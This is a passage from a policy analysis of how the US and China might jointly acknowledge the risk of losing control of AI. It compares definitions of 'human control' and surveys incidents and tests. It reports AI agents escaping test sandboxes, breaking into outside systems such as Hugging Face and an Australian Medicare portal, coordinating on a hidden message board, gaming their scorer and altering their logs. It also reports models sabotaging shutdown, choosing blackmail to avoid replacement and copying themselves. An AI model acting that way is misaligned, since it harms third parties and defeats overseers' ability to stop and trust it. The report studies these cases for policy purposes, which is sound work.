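But the United States has held to the reasoning behind the Bletchley Declaration more than to its endorsement of the text. The declaration attributed the risks of misuse and problems of control partly to the capabilities of frontier models, which "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Trump's AI Action Plan makes nearly the same observation about the models' inner workings. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September 2026 asks them to monitor "alignment", a word that the declaration connects with control. His administration has therefore accepted most of the premises without concluding that the harm could be catastrophic.

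At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, during Trump's first term, he and Xi were among the leaders who welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles. One principle, on respecting human values, included safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The phrase was modest and predates today's frontier models, but it is a precedent for Trump and Xi both accepting a text on human authority over AI.

The Bletchley Declaration is evidence of what American officials could sign without legal difficulty if the president wanted them to, but not of what the US government now believes.

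China has the same leader as in 2023, and its government has kept calling for human control of AI and signed the Paris statement. It would have trouble explaining why it could no longer accept the wording it accepted in 2023. However, it did not join the Seoul statement, which suggests that it might not accept stronger wording.

### Whether one shared text makes another easier

Diplomats like to reuse agreed language because ministries have already cleared it and a negotiator who proposes it can't easily be accused of inventing a demand. By that reasoning, the Bletchley Declaration should have been a good starting point for a bilateral text.

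There is little evidence that the Bletchley Declaration has made it easier for the two governments to acknowledge this risk together. Biden and Xi met two weeks after the summit, and the readouts mentioned at most "the risks of advanced AI systems". Neither government used the declaration's phrase about control in its account of the Geneva talks or in its Lima readout. If the declaration did not help while the US administration that accepted it was still in office, there is little reason to expect it to help much now.

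Part of the explanation may be that governments can accept a sentence more easily in a multilateral text than in a bilateral one. At Bletchley, neither government was making a concession to the other, and either would have stood out among the 28 countries if it had refused. In a bilateral statement, every word looks like a concession by one side to the other, and domestic critics would read the text more closely.

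Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement after meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as general principles without specific measures on UN reform or nuclear risks. Zhu's account of the statement does not mention AI. But the statement shows that Trump and Xi will agree to a joint text on a grave subject when it commits them to very little, and a sentence acknowledging the risk of losing control of AI would commit them to even less.

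The Bletchley Declaration would mainly help negotiators answer the objection that Beijing or Washington could never accept such language, since both already have. An American official would probably do better to quote Trump's AI Action Plan on how poorly developers understand their models, and not mention a summit held during Biden's presidency.

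## What "human control" means in Chinese and American usage

Chinese and American officials both say that people must stay in control of AI, but they mean at least four different things by this, and a government can honour any one of them while neglecting the others. Control can mean that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, or that a person judges when other weapons may use force. It can also mean that people can correct or stop an AI system, which is the sense that matters for loss of control. Finally, it can mean that the state supervises the technology and the companies that make it.

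### Nuclear decisions

The nuclear sense of "human control" is the narrowest and probably the easiest to accept. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on at Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the computers that advise whoever makes it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the next defence act has much the same scope. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month.

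Even this sense tends to broaden when people restate it. In an essay in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) describes the Lima principle as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which could also cover their storage and guidance. Sun proposes extending the principle to other strategic systems "with high deterrence potential", but concedes that somebody would first have to define them. Sun also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

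### Directive 3000.09 and "human judgment"

For other weapons, the main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must give approval again before the armed forces receive them. The exceptions include supervised defences that protect a base or ship from a mass of incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or prompt an operator for more input.

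Judgment is a looser requirement than control. A commander who knows the weapon, the area and the likely targets can exercise judgment in deciding to launch it, and then have no contact with it until it strikes. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats called "appropriate" a flexible term and said judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN and thought any change to it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version of its directive without making it clearer.

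The Senate committee's draft would make the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements are much closer to what AI researchers mean by control, although the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

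The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid rewrite carried risks, and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version curtailed human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. An American negotiator who cites the directive today is therefore citing a text the president has ordered changed. The revision may also have to define "autonomous weapons", since Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what the term means.

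The directive barely addresses loss of control outside weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons and autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The last exclusion matters because a military hacking agent is built to enter other people's computers, so it could more plausibly escape than a drone could. The directive comes closest to the wider problem when it repeats a 2020 principle that the Pentagon must be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI that shows unintended behaviour.

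### China's five conditions

China set out its position on autonomous weapons in a working paper for the same UN talks in 2022. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) reproduces the main passages. Beijing would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without any human intervention or control for the whole mission.
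- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

Because a weapon must meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, the prohibition would cover almost no weapons. A drone that hunts people without supervision would be allowed if the manufacturer had fitted an abort signal, or if its software did not learn in use. Few commanders would want a weapon that met every condition, so China would give up very little by accepting the ban. The paper defends the narrow scope by arguing that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

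Under China's definition, acceptable weapons must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene "at any time". As written, that is stricter than the American directive, which lets a weapon act while out of contact if it stays within its limits. Some weapons fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category in China's scheme. A missile that nobody can recall is not controllable enough to be acceptable, but if its software never changes, it does not meet the definition of unacceptable either.

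The American directive binds Pentagon staff and assigns tasks to named offices. The Chinese paper is a negotiating position, and Beijing has published no comparable rule for its own forces. It is therefore hard to say which country is stricter in practice.

Two of the five conditions, that nobody can stop the system and that it develops beyond what people predicted, also fairly describe an AI out of control. Beijing has therefore already put the main elements of loss of control into a diplomatic paper, but only as part of a definition of a weapon that hardly anyone would build.

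### *Kekong* and *shikong*

For AI in general, Chinese officials usually ask for systems that are *kekong* ("controllable"). Xi used the word in two senses at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. When he asked officials to ensure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable", he was talking about how the technology behaves. When he called for AI hardware and software that were *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", he was discussing advanced chips and other core technologies, where the concern is that a foreign government could cut off the supply. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips could be *kekong* in this second sense even if its operators could not stop it.

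The word has a third sense in the second AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee. In the passages that Tsinghua CISS quotes, the framework describes guardrails as filters on a model's inputs and outputs that ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so compliance is partly political and can mean that a chatbot doesn't criticise the Party. Yet the framework uses the same word, *kekong*, in a passage about strictly preventing a loss of control that could threaten human survival.

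Some Chinese specialists see these aims as parts of one task. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An American official could easily support the goal of long-term survival, but would be wary of a text that seemed to endorse Chinese censorship as a form of AI safety.

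*Shikong* ("out of control") is also ambiguous, since the framework uses it for weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists. But Chinese already has the vocabulary negotiators would need to write an unambiguous sentence. A 2025 white paper on AI agents, which Tsinghua CISS also quotes, uses the term "behavioural loss of control" for an agent that leaves its set path. It attributes this to a mismatch in the agent's objective, a failure in managing its resources, or gradual drift. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has advised the government on AI, said in a Pekingnology interview that misuse and losing control were separate categories of risk, and that losing control was the more concerning.

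### Who controls the supplier

American officials also use "control" to mean the state's power over technology, though they seldom notice the resemblance to Chinese usage. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the national security memorandum NSPM-11 requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It then requires contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* adds that vendors also may not "materially modify" a system on their own.

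In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration worried that a company might switch off or restrict something the armed forces depended on. This is close to the worry behind *zizhu kekong*, except that the untrusted supplier was American.

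Control over AI can also sound like a threat to American officials. In Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue but rejects "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. To someone with that concern, a sentence about keeping AI under control may suggest an international regulator. Adding the word "human" helps a little, but "human control" could still mean control by regulators.

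### What "super intelligence" does to the sentence

The official American name for AI, "super intelligence", makes this language harder to interpret. If negotiators put that name into Xi's usual formula, it would become "super intelligence must remain under human control". A US official would read this as a statement about all AI, but many researchers would read it as a bold promise about superhuman machines, which nobody yet has a reliable way to control.

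The opposite confusion is also possible. In October 2025 thousands of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems that outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. A reader who used the word as the US government has since September 2026 would take the statement as a call to ban AI.

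The ambiguity remains in Chinese, because Xinhua translates Trump's phrase as 超级智能, which is also a Chinese term for AI beyond human ability. A text that used "SI" would need to define it in both languages. Otherwise, Washington might report an agreement about ordinary software while scientists in both countries welcomed the same text as an agreement about superhuman machines.

### An agent that ignores a stop command

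Suppose both governments accept the sentence "AI must remain under human control", and a hospital's billing agent later keeps working after technicians order it to stop. Whether anyone has broken the agreement depends on what "human control" means.

| Sense of "human control" | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | Letting the agent decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Leaving the agent to run in the hospital indefinitely |
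| A human judges the use of force | Letting the agent attack people without a commander's judgment | The same, because billing software is not a weapon |
| People can correct or stop the system | Running an agent that its operators cannot stop | Letting the agent work unsupervised for days, if it stops when told |
| The state supervises the technology | Running the agent without the approvals or checks the state requires | An agent that ignores its operators, if the state has approved it and its owner follows the rules |

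The ignored command is a breach only in the third sense. An armed drone that ignored the same order would probably breach the American directive, which requires trained operators to have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. Under the Chinese paper, the drone would meet the condition of being impossible to stop, but it would be unacceptable only if it also met the other four conditions.

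The third and fourth senses can conflict. Suppose the agent were running a mission-critical military system and its developer was the first to notice that it no longer obeyed. NSPM-11 would require the developer to get federal approval before disabling it. The agency's own staff could presumably act sooner if they knew how. The rule may sensibly protect against a supplier with a grievance, but it strengthens the state's control over the company by slowing down one of the parties best placed to stop the agent.

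The third sense has its own gap, because it doesn't specify which human the AI must obey. When the blackmailer's agent locks the patients' records and waits for instructions, it is fully under human control. A statement that AI must obey people therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and both governments would need a separate sentence to address it.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries

The most sustained attempt at common definitions has come from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have convened since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The experts decided to write glossaries after finding that each side needed to know what the other meant by its terms, and they published the first ones in August 2024.

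In these parallel glossaries, each team defines the terms for itself. The two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks at a round in Munich in February 2025 but later defined only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Their definitions of loss of control followed on 20 January 2026.

Tsinghua CISS's definition covers both senses of *shikong*: an AI system is out of control if it departs from human aims or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which its editors keep adding to, defines loss of control as a situation in which people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The American experts list misalignment and the system's capacity for deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes.

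Both teams of experts include the failure of human oversight in their definitions, and neither limits the problem to weapons or to cases caused by criminals. Misalignment counts as a loss of control under the Chinese definition, but only as a possible cause of one under the American definition. The billing agent was therefore out of control under the Chinese definition as soon as it entered the forbidden network, but under the American definition, only once the technicians could no longer direct or oversee it. If the governments ever had to report such cases to each other, the Chinese definition would produce many more reports.

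Diplomats and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" of weapons, but the Chinese and American entries for this term also differ. The Chinese experts write that it is "not an official military term" and take it to mean that people confirm the important steps, including just before a strike. The American experts require informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An operator could meet the American requirements before launch without ever confirming the strike itself.

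The Brookings glossary gives an unusually exact definition of a catastrophic risk, as one where the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A fifth is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. An AI disaster that killed five million Americans but left infrastructure intact would not meet that definition, though it would far exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53. Negotiators would probably want a number between the two, or no number.

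The American experts also define controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" how a system makes decisions. Trump's AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, so by that account these systems would not meet the definition.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group it supports. A state has "overall control" if it pays or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan the group's operations. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the act in question. Li would put an AI system in the place of the armed group.

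The analogy doesn't fit the danger very well. An autonomous agent takes thousands of steps nobody specifically ordered, so under the stricter test it would almost never be under control. Under the looser test, a company that trained the agent and planned its work might count as controlling it even while it ignored a stop command. The tests help decide who should answer for an act, which would matter a great deal after an incident, but they don't show whether anyone could have stopped the act.

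No government has adopted any of these definitions, and Brookings states that its own are neither official nor authoritative. Neither side's definition of loss of control specifies how long people must be unable to intervene before control counts as lost, or whether switching off a system that has already copied itself restores control. The American glossary has no entry for superintelligence.

### When vagueness helps

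Diplomats often leave a word vague on purpose. When Washington and Beijing established relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledged" in the English text of their communiqué the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used 承认 (*chengren*), which can also mean "recognise", a stronger commitment. The two governments have argued about the difference ever since, but the communiqué let them open embassies without first resolving it. Anyone drafting a joint acknowledgment of AI risk could face a similar dispute, since the translator will have to choose a Chinese word for "acknowledge".

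Precision also has political drawbacks. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries and companies now compete internationally to define AI risk, each promoting the account that suits it. A government that insists on its own definition may look as if it is trying to win that competition. Dong would treat the rivalry as a way of learning under uncertainty that could lead to better coordination. That is a reasonable argument for not forcing a single definition too early, provided that officials do not have to act on one in the meantime.

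The incident channel agreed in September would require the two governments to act. If a model at a Chinese company failed to follow its operators' commands for six hours before they managed to shut it down, Chinese officials who understand human control as state supervision might see nothing to report, because the company was licensed and had told its regulator the same day. American officials who understand it as the ability to stop a system would expect a call. Both governments could have signed asentence saying that AI must remain under human control, each in good faith, without learning from it that they disagreed about what the term means.

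Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments create a process for defining urgent safety concerns. They could put the definition in a technical annex, with examples such as the six-hour case, and keep the public sentence short. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, warns in the collection with Sun that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. If Washington learned of the six-hour case from its own intelligence agencies, it might well take Beijing's silence for concealment.

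## AI incidents and tests that both governments could cite

Negotiators can now cite real cases of AI systems exceeding their limits. During 2026, AI agents from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter, and both companies published accounts of the incidents. Chinese researchers have described a similar case and tested whether Chinese and American models can copy themselves. Most of this evidence concerns misalignment. How relevant it is to loss of control depends on whether people could still stop the systems and how long they took to notice what the systems were doing.

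### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest case began in early July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

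OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

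OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents unsolvable tasks, so these agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

This is an unusually clear case of misalignment for negotiators to cite, because no criminal or foreign government was involved and OpenAI itself called the actions unintended. But the investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they described the agents as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it could redact non-public information.

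OpenAI was slow to react. According to Constantin (2026), it had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue (*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Sources told iTnews that OpenAI did not notice the July attack for a week (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had also failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

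The delay matters more to the question of control than the number of agents, because nobody can stop a system without knowing that it needs to be stopped. Under the Chinese definition in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries, the agents were out of control as soon as they departed from human aims. It is debatable whether they were out of control under the American definition, because OpenAI could have overseen them but didn't.

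### An Australian health statistics portal

During internal training in June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI admitted that the model "discovered a way to gain non-public access", ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model reached medical records. AI agents had also affected the websites of three other Australian agencies, without reaching sensitive records.

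OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed Australian officials 12 days after the email (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach.

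Some security specialists doubted that the incident was a hack. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's own code sent visitors to a service that required no password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could not understand why "an AI agent reading a website" was getting so much attention. OpenAI's apology three days later weakened that objection, because retrieving credentials and running commands goes beyond reading a website. But when the doubts appeared, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

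In that apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help governments respond to such behaviour by AI, "whether malicious or unintentional". The Bletchley Declaration makes almost the same distinction, so both governments have already accepted the category this incident falls into.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other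 case as severe.

These cases are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face intrusion because the configuration error led the models to believe that the real companies they attacked were fictional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the attacks partly to this error, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

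The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because a government ran the test, officials elsewhere could cite it without relying on a company's account of its own product.

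The mildest cases are the most awkward for Washington. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", notified each agency and briefed the White House.

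IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Unintended actions are therefore not confined to the most capable models, which could matter to negotiators who want to limit an agreement to frontier AI.

### A Chinese incident and tests in both countries

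China has at least one published case of its own. Around the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The researchers learned of it from security alerts and at first suspected an ordinary breach. The episode was much smaller than the Hugging Face intrusion but the same kind of failure.

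Researchers in both countries have also run deliberate tests.

| Tester and date | Models | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, December 2024 | One from Meta, one from Alibaba | Repeatedly told each model to make a separate working copy of itself | Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials, Alibaba's in 90% |
| Fudan University, March 2025 | 32 AI systems | Extended the test to more systems | 11 could copy themselves |
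| Palisade Research (US), May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, among others | Told the model to allow itself to be shut down, then started a shutdown | o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | 16 models from several developers | Gave a model at a fictional company a reason to resist being replaced, and a chance to blackmail an executive | Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% |
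| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Leading Chinese and American models | Compared seven risks, including self-replication and deception, with a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk | None crossed a red line; some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception |
| Concordia AI, November 2025 | 50 models from 15 developers | Scored four areas, including loss of control, by combining tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | The highest risk scores had risen over the previous year |

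In the main Fudan trials, the researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the results mostly show that they can. A model that can copy itself is dangerous only if it, or someone using it, has a reason to do so. The Palisade and Anthropic tests come closer to showing an inclination, but in artificial situations.

Chinese testers also disagree about what counts as serious. The Fudan team announced in the title of its first paper that AI had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Seven months later the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had developed its framework with Concordia AI, found that no model had crossed its own red line for the same risk. If the two governments promised to act when a model crossed a red line, they would first have to agree on which definition to use.

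Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. The tests better show that researchers in both countries look for the same behaviours and find some of them in each other's models. Some companies also act on their own test results. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests.

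### From broken limits to catastrophe

The incidents and tests are good evidence that AI systems exceed their limits without anyone asking them to, but much weaker evidence that such a system could cause a catastrophe. To cause one, a system would have to keep running after people tried to stop it and do damage on a national scale, and no published case shows either. At OpenAI, activity on the message board wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended, which suggests that the agents still depended on the company's computers. However, Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after the period the investigators examined.

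Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models at both companies seemed to be trying to finish their assigned evaluations and did not appear to have goals of their own. One Claude model stopped its attack when it identified the system it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

That is somewhat reassuring, but a system without goals of its own can still treat human oversight as an obstacle to its task. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they tried to alter the records of their actions. But they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

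In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with 1970s studies that claimed apes had learned language. They argued that the scheming research relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper comparisons, and described models in human terms that the evidence did not justify. This criticism applies well to the blackmail test, in which Anthropic designed the situation to leave the model few other options, but less well to the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody staged.

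Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued the same year that AI is a "normal technology" and that catastrophic misalignment remains speculative. They expect organisations to hand over important work only as systems prove reliable, so that most failures occur where the stakes are low. A failure involving a portal of health statistics fits that expectation, but OpenAI's behaviour before July fits it less well, because the company kept going after it had seen its models leave their test environment.

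One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incidents can't confirm or refute these forecasts. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, including whether particular training reinforced it. The findings would help show whether developers can fix the problem or should expect it to grow.

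### How governments and state media described the incidents

The Trump administration has treated the incidents mainly as a security problem for companies to solve. IANS reported that Anthropic's October disclosure, which followed September's voluntary accord, prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. Trump called an AI takeover a "hoax" in a post less than three weeks after OpenAI and METR published their reports on Hugging Face.

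American officials testing Chinese models have mostly looked for dangers other than loss of control. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models far more likely than American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. That is a risk of misuse, and Beijing would be unlikely to endorse a finding that Chinese products are less safe.

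Australia, an American ally, was more direct. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the agent's access to the Medicare data to climbing a low fence. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said, according to ABC News. The United States and China have not described a particular incident as plainly in any text they both accepted.

The October 2026 programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV covered the Hugging Face and Australian cases in some detail and stressed that OpenAI had taken nearly three months to tell Australia. It also mistakenly named the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website instead of the Medicare portal. The mistake is understandable, because researchers at the nonprofit Transluce had found agents probing the institute's website in the same period. Still, a joint text would need more careful sources than television reports.

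The programme gave Chinese viewers the argument that the risk is shared. It showed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying that no country wants AI to take over, and his colleague Yoshua Bengio listing loss of human control among the three main dangers. But it also cited analysts who thought the real purpose of America's light regulation was to preserve its technological hegemony. It praised the openness of Chinese models and did not mention Alibaba's agent.

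If a joint text cited only the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Beijing could present it as an American admission of fault, which would give Washington a good reason to reject it. Adding the Alibaba case and the Fudan tests would make the evidence more balanced. In Fudan's first test, the Chinese model was better at copying itself than the other model tested.

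## Scientific assessments approved by governments

In November 2021, in Glasgow, the United States and China issued a joint declaration on climate change, saying they were "alarmed" by scientific reports and naming one by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists had already described the danger, and both governments had approved a summary of the findings that August, so their diplomats did not have to argue about how serious it was.

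Nothing equivalent exists for AI. Two international assessments published in 2026 describe loss of control, but governments did not approve the wording of either. The United States declined to back one and voted against appointing the experts who wrote the other.

### From nomination to communiqué

Governments usually start the process by proposing experts. A government that has sent its own scientist will find it harder to dismiss the result as another country's propaganda. The experts then draft the assessment from published research. They can write that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, which few ministries would volunteer about their own country's industry.

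Reviewers, often including officials, comment on the drafts, and the writers normally decide which comments to accept. By this stage, a government may accept a sentence it would not have written itself, because it only has to decide whether it dislikes the sentence enough to dispute it with a group of scientists.

The bodies differ most in how they approve reports. In the IPCC, governments go through the summary line by line, while other bodies let the experts publish on their own authority. Governments adopt any of an assessment's words as their own only in the last step, when they cite it in a communiqué. The verb they choose matters, because to "endorse" a report is to accept its findings, to "welcome" it is friendly but vaguer, and to "note" it commits a government to almost nothing.

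### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. Britain provides its secretariat, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for the first full edition (2025). China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official. The nominees could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say.

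That edition defines loss of control as a hypothetical future situation in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Under this strict definition, the hospital's billing agent would not count as a loss of control while technicians had a realistic plan for shutting down every copy, even if the plan took a week.

The experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they disagreed about whether it might happen within several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A government could therefore accurately cite the report to show that experts take loss of control seriously as a possible catastrophe, but not that they expect it.

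The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. The chair's office announced it in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) as the work of more than 100 experts. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still described expert opinion as divided. They still judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control in this sense, though the relevant abilities were improving. They finished the report five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't help negotiators interpret that incident.

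China backed the second edition and the United States did not, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. Zeng is still a contributor, but Khan is not. American scientists stayed, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. So did Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. Their participation helps anyone defending the report against the charge that only people alarmed about AI wrote it.

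American backing for the first edition was also weaker than it looks, because Biden's officials had handled the American side of the work and the report appeared nine days after Trump took office. No American official appears to have explained publicly why the Trump administration declined to back the second edition. It may have objected to the content, or to endorsing an international document on AI safety two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

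### The UN's scientific panel

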